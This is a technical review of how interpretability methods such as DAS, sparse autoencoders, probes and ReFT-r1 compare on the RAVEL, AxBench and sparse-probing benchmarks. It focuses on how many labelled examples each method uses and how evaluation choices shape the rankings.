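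RLAP's lead over DAS on laureates comes entirely from Iso. DAS has the higher Cause on all five laureate attributes, averaging 50.7 against RLAP's 39.4, but its Iso is only 42.4 against 80.9. Birth year accounts for about half of the difference in the final score. On that attribute, DAS disturbs nearly everything (Iso 13.9) and still rarely produces the right year (Cause 7.5), while RLAP changes almost nothing and scores 45.6. MDAS, which trains on both requirements, reaches 69.2 on laureates, so the DAS result reflects its objective more than the value of counterfactual labels.

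Ranking by Cause alone would instead reward methods for copying much of the activation. Principal components do this, and they have the highest Cause of any trained method, averaging 53.1 over the five types in the Entity setting, compared with 47.7 for DAS and 32.5 for MDAS. For most attributes, their best Disentangle score came from the largest set of components that Huang and colleagues tried. A learning curve for RAVEL should therefore show Cause and Iso separately, because a method could raise its combined score just by learning to leave the activation unchanged.

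Verbs show how this can happen when the training labels don't cover the test. Almost every verb has its own past tense, so knowing that "write" becomes "wrote" doesn't help much in predicting the past tense of most other verbs. In the Entity setting, MDAS changes the past tense correctly in only 1.2% of interventions. Its overall Cause on verbs is 8.8 and its Iso is 90.2, so it scores 49.5, about what a method that copied nothing would score. DAS, which uses fewer labels, scores slightly higher on the same verbs, at 51.8.

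Labels also seem to help most when they cover the entities in the test. MDAS leads the SAE by 11.5 points on unseen entities and by 18.8 on familiar entities in new prompts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two settings also differ in their test prompts and perhaps in the number of training pairs.

### How many pairs did DAS train on?

RAVEL varies the kind of supervision but not the amount. The paper has no learning curve, and it reports the number of test pairs but no total for training pairs. That total can't be determined from the public release either. According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, the release has a list of entities and a list of prompt templates for each entity type, both split into training, validation and test parts, so the number of pairs depends on how the investigator combines them.

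The 400 training cities in the Entity setting allow 400 × 399 = 159,600 ordered pairs, before counting the different prompts for each. DAS might have trained on a thousand of these or on most of them. Without the total, nobody can tell whether DAS needed a large training set to beat RLAP, or whether RLAP would beat DAS on a smaller set than Huang and colleagues used.

### Giving the SAE the same pairs

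Letting the SAE use counterfactual pairs as well makes the comparison fairer. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, did this for country and continent. GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019, could answer only with five worked examples in the prompt. Chaudhary and Geiger removed cities that took more than one token and cities the model gave wrong answers for, which left 40.

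From these they generated 3,200 interventions, half targeting the country and half the continent, and used 2,240 for training, 320 for validation and 640 for testing. They trained a mask over neurons, a mask over the features of each of four public SAEs, and DAS together with a mask on this data. Every method therefore had the same labels, which were all derived from 80 facts about 40 cities.

DAS still scored far higher than the SAEs and the neurons, and the gaps cannot be due to the number of pairs. At layer 1, for interventions on the country, DAS scored 94, the best SAE (from OpenAI) 73, the neurons 71, and the other three SAEs between 43 and 59. At layer 5, DAS again scored 94, the neurons 73, and the SAEs between 44 and 70.

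Two other differences may explain part of these gaps. First, some of the SAEs damaged the model before any intervention. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer 1 activation with an SAE's reconstruction, the model gave the right country for only 56% of the prompts with one SAE and 1% with another. OpenAI's SAE preserved the right answer for 95%, so reconstruction error explains little of its 21-point deficit. Second, the test suits a flexible method like DAS, because the interventions are split at random and the same 40 cities appear in both the training and test sets. It therefore doesn't measure how DAS would do on new cities.

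The score of about 72 for neurons overstates how well the mask separated country from continent. To change the country, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, and the continent stayed correct 46% of the time. To change the continent, it copied 12%, and the continent changed correctly 48% of the time. Copying nearly all or nearly none of the neurons would give similar results if almost half of the pairs share a continent. OpenAI's SAE shows a similar pattern, so DAS may be the only method in this experiment that substantially separated the two attributes.

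### From attribute labels to 7,000 examples

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, adopted the same approach on a larger scale. Its RAVEL test uses three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of laureates (country of birth, field and gender). For each SAE, the test trains a multi-task mask over the features on 7,000 labelled examples, half for Cause and half for Iso, and evaluates it on 3,000 others. An SAE's RAVEL score can thus depend on attribute labels in the original benchmark but on thousands of counterfactual answers in SAEBench.

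The scores are higher under the newer procedure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a Disentangle score of 0.706 for a public SAE with about 65,000 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B. In the original RAVEL results, the SAE averages about 52 out of 100 on the same six attributes in the Entity setting and 47 in the Context setting, so the narrower choice of attributes doesn't explain the rise. Training the selection on counterfactual pairs may have raised the score, but so may the newer model and a dictionary four times as large.

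DAS keeps its lead here too. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 by combining MDAS with a multi-task mask. They trained this combination for ten passes over the data instead of two because it has more parameters. In the original paper, MDAS leads the SAE by about 27 points on the six attributes in the Context setting, while the gap between 0.87 and 0.706 is about 16 points. The SAE's extra labels may explain part of the smaller gap, but testing this properly would require applying both selection procedures to the same dictionary.

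Most later work uses the RAVEL test to compare SAEs with each other. For example, *C²R* (2026) reports that its new training constraint for SAEs leaves the RAVEL score roughly unchanged. Every SAE in SAEBench gets the same 7,000 examples, so unequal numbers of labels cannot explain the differences in their scores.

These studies also show how much noise would affect a learning curve. Chanin ran the test five times on one fixed SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the Disentangle score but 0.019 for Cause, so two single runs would need to differ by about 0.075 in Cause for the difference to be reliable. Retraining the SAE adds more variation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average Disentangle score of 0.717 for one type of SAE, with a standard deviation of 0.009 over five training runs. All of these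 figures come from masks trained on the full training set, and the noise could well be larger with fewer examples.

### HyperDAS and 84,000 pairs per entity type

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does report the number of training pairs used. HyperDAS is a hypernetwork, a network that produces settings for another procedure. It takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the activations for the base and source prompts, then chooses which tokens to intervene on and which subspace to swap. MDAS, by contrast, always intervenes at the last token of the entity's name.

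For cities, the training set has 34,899 Cause examples and 49,500 Iso examples, or 84,399 in total. Laureates, physical objects and verbs have the same total, and occupations have 83,496. Training makes five passes over these data. The test prompts are new, but most of their entities appear in training, so the experiment resembles RAVEL's Context setting. Equal numbers of pairs cover very different numbers of facts, because RAVEL has 3,552 cities but only 563 physical objects.

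On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. Both methods used the same training examples, but HyperDAS had more freedom to choose where to intervene and used about 2.4 times as much computation in the one case Sun and colleagues measured. The 76.0 for MDAS is not directly comparable with the 65.6 on Llama2-7B, because the newer dataset leaves out some attributes, including the definitions and pronunciations of verbs.

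The extra freedom also let the hypernetwork do well on the Iso half of the score without isolating the attribute. In early versions, it could detect which attribute the base prompt asked about, and it learned not to intervene when that wasn't the target attribute, for example when the prompt asked for the country and the target was the latitude. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute. A method that can find such shortcuts may improve with more labelled pairs without getting better at locating the concept, so an experiment that measures learning curves would need the same safeguard.

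HyperDAS also comes closest to varying the amount of training data on RAVEL. Sun and colleagues trained one version on all five entity types together (421,092 examples), and the average score fell from 84.7 to 80.7. For occupations, Cause rose from 50.4 to 75.7 while Iso fell from 99.1 to 82.1. But the additional examples concern other entity types, so the result shows the effect of sharing one network among several tasks, not the effect of having more or fewer labels for the same concept.

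Chaudhary and Geiger, Karvonen and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues each report one training size per setting. The RAVEL experiment in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* changes the source of the answers but not their number, and DAS stays ahead there too.

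## AxBench: 144 labelled texts per concept

AxBench comes closer than RAVEL to a comparison at equal label budgets. For each concept, Wu and colleagues gave every method that learns from labelled texts the same set of 144. They tested how well each method recognises the concept in new text and how well it makes the model write about the concept.

AxBench's class labels apply to single texts, not counterfactual pairs, so its results cannot show how DAS or a mask would rank with 144 pairs, but they do indicate how much a ranking can change with the same number of labelled texts.

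### Casino terms in a list of noble houses

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with short descriptions written by a language model. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each answer. Another 72 answers without the concept serve as negative texts.

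In one example from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which extends the benchmark's data, the concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos" and the instruction asks for some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. A positive text answers the question but includes casino terms. An unsteered model would hardly ever do this, so when a steered model does, the steering is almost certainly the cause.

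Wu and colleagues report 36,216 texts for 500 concepts, about half the 72,000 needed if every concept had its own 144. That total matches 72 positive texts for each concept (36,000) plus 216 negative texts that the concepts share, 72 for each of the benchmark's three genres (prose, code and mathematics). Adding a concept therefore requires only 72 new texts. The saving is the same for every method, so it does not affect the ranking, but it matters to anyone estimating how many texts "144 texts per concept" requires.

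Every concept in AxBench comes with an SAE feature that supposedly represents it, but the feature descriptions are generated automatically and can be wrong. The plain SAE method uses the feature with the matching description, even if another feature in the dictionary represents the concept better. This choice of concepts therefore may not favour SAEs as much as it seems to.

### How AxBench scores detection and steering

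To detect a concept, a method scores every token in a text, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. Wu and colleagues measure how well these scores separate held-out texts with the concept from those without it, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

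For steering, the method supplies a direction w, and the investigator adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers an instruction:

h_new = h + αw

A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it responds to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

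score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark, prints some scored outputs. When steered towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, Gemma-2-9B answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide fits the concept but scores 0 because it ignores the instruction.

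Steering is a looser test than an interchange intervention because it has no single correct answer and the added vector may be larger than anything the model produces by itself. A direction can steer well even if the model makes little use of it when processing ordinary text. The steering scores thus measure control over the output and are weaker evidence about where the model stores a concept.

### Training ReFT-r1

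Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one direction for both tasks. Training starts from an instruction x and a response y that contains the concept. At each token i, the procedure measures how strongly the activation points along w:

a_i = ReLU(h_i · w)

It then averages the k largest of these values over the text and adds that multiple of w to the activation at every token:

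h_i,new = h_i + (1/k)(sum of the k largest a) w

The language model continues its computation from the altered activations and predicts the response one token at a time. The loss has two terms:

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens, altered activations) + λ Σ a_i, where the second sum leaves out the k largest values

The first term is small when adding w makes the response with the concept more probable, so it trains w to steer. The second pushes the values at all other tokens towards zero, so that only a few tokens in a text produce a strong reading, as detection requires. Gradient descent adjusts w while the language model stays frozen. After training, a_i is the detection score and w is the steering direction, and the investigator chooses a steering strength α for each concept.

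Because of the first term, ReFT-r1 also gets more supervision than a probe from the same number of texts. For the answer about noble houses, a probe is trained only on the label 1, while ReFT-r1 is trained to predict every token.

The same is true of the benchmark's finetuning methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small additions to the model's weights, and low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT) trains an edit to its activations. Both learn to reproduce the wording of the 72 positive texts, so they may not need the negative ones.

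### A good detector can steer badly

The scores below are averages over the two layers of each model, except for full finetuning, which Wu and colleagues ran only on the smaller model.

| Method | What it does with the labelled texts | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing; it uses a description of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns to write the positive texts | – | 0.741 |
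| Full finetuning | Learns to write the positive texts | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Learns to write the positive texts | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns to write them, with a sparse detector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts one average from another | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Nothing; it uses feature descriptions | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Chooses the best-separating feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
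| Linear artificial tomography | Finds the main direction among activation differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal components | Finds the main direction of variation | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Learns to write the positive texts | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Trains a classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAE-A is the most useful row for a study of label budgets. It uses the same dictionary as the plain SAE, but keeps the feature whose highest activations give the best AUROC on the labelled texts. This raises the mean detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap between the SAE and difference-in-means, the best detector. Most of the SAE's apparent weakness at detection therefore came from choosing features without labels.

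The bag-of-words classifier scores 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A, even though it only counts the words in a text and uses none of the language model's activations. Many AxBench concepts must therefore be detectable from vocabulary alone, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found anything specific to the model.

In steering, the same labels barely change the SAE's score, which goes from 0.165 to 0.157. The feature that best detects a concept is therefore no better at producing it than the feature with the matching description. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar result across several tasks and steering methods. Selecting the few features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour did not reliably find the best features for steering.

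The linear probe's rank changes the most between the two tests. It scores 0.940 in detection, within 0.002 of the top, but 0.098 in steering, below the plain SAE, which used none of the labelled texts. The probe had the same number of labels in both tests, so with 144 labels, a probe looks better than an SAE if only detection is measured and worse if only steering is measured.

One reason may be that the best direction for classifying texts differs from the best direction for steering. A probe can use any combination of neurons that separates the two groups, including neurons that merely cancel out noise, so its direction may not match how the activations move when the concept appears. Jørgensen and Hansen make the same point about an SAE's encoder and decoder, and therefore use the decoder's vectors to represent features. Difference-in-means follows the movement of the activations, and it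 steers more than twice as well as the probe with the same texts.

The tuning may also have lowered the probe's steering score. For methods that can detect concepts, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the best detection scores. A probe tuned for steering might score above 0.098, though it would have to improve a great deal to match ReFT-r1.

Training on a language-modelling loss is not enough for good steering either. The supervised steering vector is trained to make the positive texts more probable, as ReFT-r1 is, but scores only 0.026. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* uses a preference objective instead. It trains on 72 examples per concept, each with a preferred response that contains the concept and a rejected response that just follows the instruction. This method steers better than methods with a language-modelling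 objective and narrows the gap with prompting. It needs no more texts with the concept than AxBench already supplies, so the gain comes from the objective and the added rejected responses.

The gaps between methods vary across layers, which the averages don't show. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the methods are nearly tied, with ReFT-r1 scoring 0.633, LoRA 0.637 and prompting 0.698. In layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the scores are 0.401, 0.580 and 1.072. Much of prompting's lead comes from the larger model, which follows instructions better. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced the prompting result on Gemma-2-9B, obtaining 1.079.

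### From 6 examples to 144

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues varied the number of labels by training ReFT-r1 on between 6 and 144 examples for each of ten concepts, with three random seeds. They measured detection and steering. Performance improved with more examples and then levelled off, so ReFT-r1 would probably gain little from a larger training set, at least on those ten concepts.

Wu and colleagues measured a learning curve only for ReFT-r1, so their results cannot show where it would cross the curve for SAEs. The plain SAE would be easy to add because it uses none of the labelled texts, so its curve is a horizontal line. SAE-A would need its own runs at 6, 12 or 24 examples, because it uses the labels to choose a feature and could choose poorly when there are few. Studies of sparse probing do plot curves for both probes and SAEs, but for classification, not steering.

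Taking the missing SAE line from the main results would not work well, because those scores are averages over 500 concepts and the curve uses only ten. If those ten are easier than average, ReFT-r1 would appear to overtake the SAE with fewer labels than it needs.

Another problem with the steering curve is that training examples are only part of the label budget. AxBench also rates 70 outputs for each concept to choose a steering strength. If the experiment with ten concepts follows the same procedure, and each rated output counts as one label, the budget per concept runs from 76 labels (6 training examples plus 70 ratings) to 214 (144 plus 70). The training set therefore grows 24-fold along the axis, while the total grows less than threefold. Detection needs no steering strength, so its curve comes closer to showing how well a method works with few labels.

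### Features that write, not read

SAE-A chooses features by what activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that this is the wrong criterion for steering, because many features respond to a concept in the input but barely affect the output. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model activates strongly on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it slightly or moderately, the model's output had nothing to do with "primary". At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing a text in which "primary" had just appeared. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 promotes words such as "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

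To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score, which needs no labelled text. They first multiply the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into predictions. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified, and look up which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest as its next word. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains |V| tokens, then

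P = (1 − r/|V|) p

output score = P(feature amplified) − P(feature unchanged)

A score near zero means that amplifying the feature does not bring its own words into the output. Calculating the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor. In both Gemma-2 models, high output scores appear mostly in the later layers, and few features have both a high output score and a close match with the words that activate them. This would explain SAE-A's result, because the 144 class labels help to find a feature that detects the concept, and amplifying such a feature seldom makes the model express the concept.

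Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B and removed every feature with an output score below a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Filter at 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Filter at 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
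| LoRA, from Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The strictest filter brings the SAE above ReFT-r1 in layer 31 and fairly close to it in layer 20. But a large part of the improvement appears before any filtering. In layer 31, the difference between the two unfiltered SAE results accounts for 0.247 of the 0.330 rise in score, or about three quarters. In layer 20, it accounts for 29%. Arad and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from a different sample of instructions or from the instability of a language model as judge.

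The two teams also averaged the ratings differently, which probably contributed. Wu and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each output, then average those means. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five outputs, then take the harmonic mean. In an example with five fluent outputs, two have the concept but ignore the instruction, two follow the instruction but lack the concept, and one does both. The first method gives scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, which average 0.4. The second gives average ratings of 1.2 for concept, 1.2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and a score of 1.38. Averaging the ratings first never lowers the score, and it raises the score most for a method that often fails on one rating. The scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA come from the original procedure, so the comparison with them favours the SAE.

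The filter also changes the set of concepts. When Arad and colleagues drop a feature, they drop its concept from the average rather than look for a better feature for it, while the other methods are averaged over all 500 concepts. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features they sampled from every layer, so a stricter one may leave a small minority. The experiment is good evidence that the output score predicts which features can steer, but it does not show how well an SAE would steer towards a concept that the investigator has chosen in advance.

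### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen combined the output score with a much larger supply of class labels. The labels are topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used eleven forums, including physics, law, cooking and sports. They compared every tag in a forum with every feature in an SAE and kept the best matches, instead of starting with a list of concepts and looking for a feature for each.

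The matching treats each feature as a tiny classifier. For every post, Jørgensen and Hansen compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and predict that the post has the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and score the predictions with a calibrated F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that have the tag and activate the feature, FP is the number that activate the feature without the tag, and FN is the number that have the tag but do not activate the feature. The weight c depends on how common the tag is. With the settings that Jørgensen and Hansen chose, c is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a false positive counts roughly ten times as much as a false negative. The labels are noisy, because a user who mentions Europe in passing may not tag the post "europe".

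Jørgensen and Hansen then discard tags with fewer than 50 occurrences and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best remaining pairs from each forum. To steer, they clamp the feature, fixing its activation at a chosen value at every token. For each pair they try 20 values on 20 instructions, using cross-validation so that they never test a value on the instructions they used to choose it.

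They ran the experiment on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B and plotted the scores next to AxBench's reference lines. On several forums, SAE steering scores about as high as AxBench's LoRA, which scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the same model. That is roughly three to four times the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported for Gemma-2-9B. SAE steering stays below prompting, which scored 1.075 and 1.072 in AxBench.

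### Better features, more labels or easier concepts?

The pipeline does seem to select better features. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards each feature's original Neuronpedia description instead of its Stack Exchange tag, the pipeline's features still did better than randomly chosen ones, so new names cannot account for the whole improvement. The output score contributed little. Features chosen only for matching a tag steered almost as well, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because a feature that correlates with a topic need not cause the model to write about it.

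That finding seems to conflict with the result for SAE-A, which also picks features by how well they match class labels but gained nothing in steering. An important difference is that SAE-A has to return a feature for each of 500 given concepts, however poor the best match is, while Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline can skip any tag that no feature matches well. The comparison with Neuronpedia descriptions does not remove this advantage, because the selected features and the random ones have different descriptions, and some descriptions are easier to steer towards.

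The number of labels could matter as well, but no experiment isolates it. AxBench has 72 positive texts for each concept, and a Stack Exchange tag can qualify with 50. A tag has far more negative examples, though, since every other post in the forum can serve as one. Jørgensen and Hansen come closest to testing the effect. A simpler version of their score performed badly in early trials and well later, and they suspect this is because they had raised the minimum number of occurrences from 20 to 50. Even if they are right, raising the minimum removes rare tags rather than giving any tag more labels, and the SAE may also represent those rare tags worst.

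Choosing the steering strength also uses labels. Jørgensen and Hansen use four-way cross-validation, so they choose the strength using 15 of the 20 instructions, which give 300 outputs and 900 ratings, compared with 70 outputs and 210 ratings in AxBench. They state that AxBench applied one strength to all features, but AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept, so tuning each feature is not new. The extra ratings are also unlikely to explain much, because when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and the features' public descriptions, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's.

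In that rerun, clamping alone did not raise the scores of random Gemma features much above the original ones. Wu and colleagues had also found that clamping did not help on Gemma. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a study of a single concept in a Llama model, found that clamping did help, although prompting still worked better. Clamping may suit some models more than others.

Jørgensen and Hansen also adjusted their thresholds by hand, based on how well the steered outputs matched their tags on seven forums in layer 32. A count of labelled posts does not include this kind of supervision. They held out layer 17 and four forums as a check. In *Methodological disaster zone*, notes to a comic song about the dispute, Potts (2026), one of AxBench's creators, argues that supervision tends to enter SAE research in such ways, for example when researchers adjust a set-up until it gives the results they expect.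 Jørgensen and Hansen are open about this and describe their pipeline as supervised.

The choice of concepts probably explains a substantial part of the gain. The pipeline keeps the 50 tags and features that fit each other best, so it tests only concepts that the SAE is known to represent well. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the minimum of 50 occurrences may also favour popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned. Tags such as "dinosaur" and "China" are also simpler than AxBench's automatic feature descriptions, many of which are harder to work into an answer and harder for a judge to recognise.

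Prompting is a useful control because it involves no SAE, so its clearly higher scores with the tags than with Neuronpedia descriptions must be due to the concepts or their wording. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels cannot be the full explanation. On the rating for the concept alone, SAE steering trailed far behind prompting with Neuronpedia descriptions, but the gap mostly closed with the tags. This is a fair point, and it shows that the selected features do produce the concepts their tags name. But the gap would also be expected to narrow if the pipeline had dropped every concept that the SAE represents poorly, since prompting has no such weaknesses to remove.

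The claim that SAEs match LoRA is less well supported. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's 500 concepts and from layers 20 and 31. Nobody trained a LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, where it might have improved as prompting did. AxBench's LoRA may also score lower than a LoRA can. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 for Wu and colleagues' LoRA. That experiment lists 48 training examples with each concept, fewer than AxBench's 72, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the original LoRA's lower score.

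The result may not hold for other models either. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs and could not steer it well.

A matched comparison would fix the list of tags before anyone looks at the SAE, and keep the tags for which the SAE has no good feature. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the SAE pipeline would then learn from the same tagged posts and use the same number of rated outputs to choose a strength. Repeating this with 10, 50 and 250 posts per tag would show whether the extra labels helped the SAE.

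## Sparse probing with 2 to 1,024 labelled examples

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary probes and SAE-based probes on the same labelled texts, at 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024. Access to the SAE probes did not improve average performance at any size, even the smallest. SAEs might help most when labels are scarce, because an SAE's dictionary is complete before anyone labels texts for a particular concept. AxBench could not test this, because Wu and colleagues varied the number of labels for only one method.

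### Two kinds of probe on 113 datasets

The study uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They range from simple ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on every text and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20. They scored each probe by AUROC on held-out test sets averaging 1,945 examples.

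Five baseline methods learn from the activation itself: logistic regression (the linear probe of earlier sections), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), and a small neural network. Each has ten possible settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights.

An SAE probe first passes the activation through a public SAE from GemmaScope. For every feature i, the procedure then computes

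d_i = | mean of f_i over texts with the concept − mean of f_i over texts without it |

where f_i is the feature's value. It keeps the k features with the largest d_i and fits a logistic regression to them, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 and k = 128 with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, which gives six SAE probes for each dataset.

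The same n labelled texts are used to select the features, fit the classifier and choose its settings, so both kinds of probe have a label budget of n. This budget excludes the labels used to choose the layer (layer 20), the values of k and the type of SAE. The researchers made those choices from test scores in experiments with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, which they acknowledge as a slight leakage of test data. Even a probe trained on two labels therefore relies on choices that used thousands of labels. The choices helped both kinds of probe, since layer 20 was the best layer for the baselines and the chosen SAEs made the best SAE probes.

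### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues call their main test the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method available to a practitioner. For each dataset and training size, they train the five baselines, choose the one with the highest validation AUROC, and record its test AUROC. They then add the SAE probes to the quiver and repeat the selection. They measure the SAE probes' contribution as the second test AUROC minus the first.

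Two invented datasets show how this differs from a direct contest:

| | Dataset A, validation | Dataset A, test | Dataset B, validation | Dataset B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| SAE probe | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

On dataset A, the SAE probe scores better in validation, so the practitioner switches to it and loses 0.03 on the test set. On dataset B, the practitioner keeps the baseline, so the SAE probe contributes zero even though it would have scored 0.07 higher. Comparing test scores directly puts the SAE probe ahead by 0.02 on average, while the quiver test gives −0.015 because it counts the SAE probe's wins only when the practitioner could have chosen the probe without seeing the test labels.

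This distinction changed the researchers' own conclusion. In an earlier blog post, Kantamneni and Engels had compared one SAE probe with the best of five baselines on over 60 datasets. The SAE probe won in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples, but its largest losses were also at the small sizes. When results vary this much, picking the better test score each time makes a second method look useful even if nobody could have known in advance when to choose it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that some early wins came from very noisy datasets, where validation scores did not reliably identify the better method.

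Validation is unreliable with very few labels. With two or three examples, Kantamneni and colleagues cannot hold any out, so they choose by AUROC on the training set, where almost any method scores perfectly. With 4 to 12 examples, they train on all but two and test on those two. If the two are from different classes, the AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With 13 to 128 examples, they use six-fold cross-validation, which holds out only two or three examples per fold at the low end of that range.

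Ties are therefore common at the smallest sizes, and the researchers break them in favour of the SAE probe with the smallest dictionary and then the largest k. The quiver usually selects an SAE probe at these sizes, so the test in effect compares a baseline directly with the 128-feature probe on the 16,000-feature SAE. A failure to select SAE probes thus can't explain the lack of an average gain at these sizes.

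### No average gain at any size

The 20 training sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about 39% larger than the one before. Thirteen are below 128 examples, and six of those are below 13, so most of the measurements use few labels.

Adding SAE probes to the quiver did not meaningfully improve the average test score across the 113 datasets at any of the 20 training sizes. With abundant, balanced data, the quiver selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. There was no improvement on Llama-3.1-8B either. SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression when the two were compared directly, without the quiver, so noisy selection is not the only reason for the negative result.

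The result counts against a plausible argument that SAE probes should do better when labels are scarce. An SAE probe on Gemma-2-9B has to fit only 16 or 128 weights, while an ordinary probe has to fit about 3,500. If the dictionary already contained a feature for the concept, a few labels might be enough to find it, and statistical theory gives reasons to expect this early advantage. But the labels also have to pick the right features out of thousands. With one text from each class, d_i is the difference between two texts, so any difference in topic or style counts as much as the concept.

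Subhash and Josh offer another explanation, which is that an SAE discards information when it describes an activation with a small number of features. In their data, SAE probes tended to do better relative to the baselines when a single feature could perform the task. An average over 113 datasets can therefore hide advantages on concepts that the dictionary represents well. To use those advantages, an investigator would need to know which concepts the dictionary represents well, and a handful of validation examples is seldom enough to identify them.

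These experiments measure classification, not causal localization, because none of them intervenes on the model. If ordinary probes classified better with 20 labels, that would not show that their directions control the model better. In AxBench, for example, SAE-A was good at detection but not at steering.

A good sparse-probing score is also weak evidence of the dictionary's quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports strong scores even for SAEs whose core components stayed at their random starting values. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This matters to anyone who ranks SAEs by these scores. Chanin notes that SAEBench has added a test based on the 113 datasets, so it can now be used this way.

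### Rare classes, wrong labels and French

Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, in 19 steps. SAE probes tended to be selected from the quiver when the classes were most unequal but, as before, adding them to the quiver gave no average improvement.

To test the effect of label noise, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels. They couldn't use the quiver because the validation labels were also wrong, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, and logistic regression did better on average. The earlier blog post had found the opposite, with the SAE probe ahead on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong and on more than 60% at higher rates. That comparison used a larger SAE and a different number of features, so the SAE probe's performance under noise may depend on those choices.

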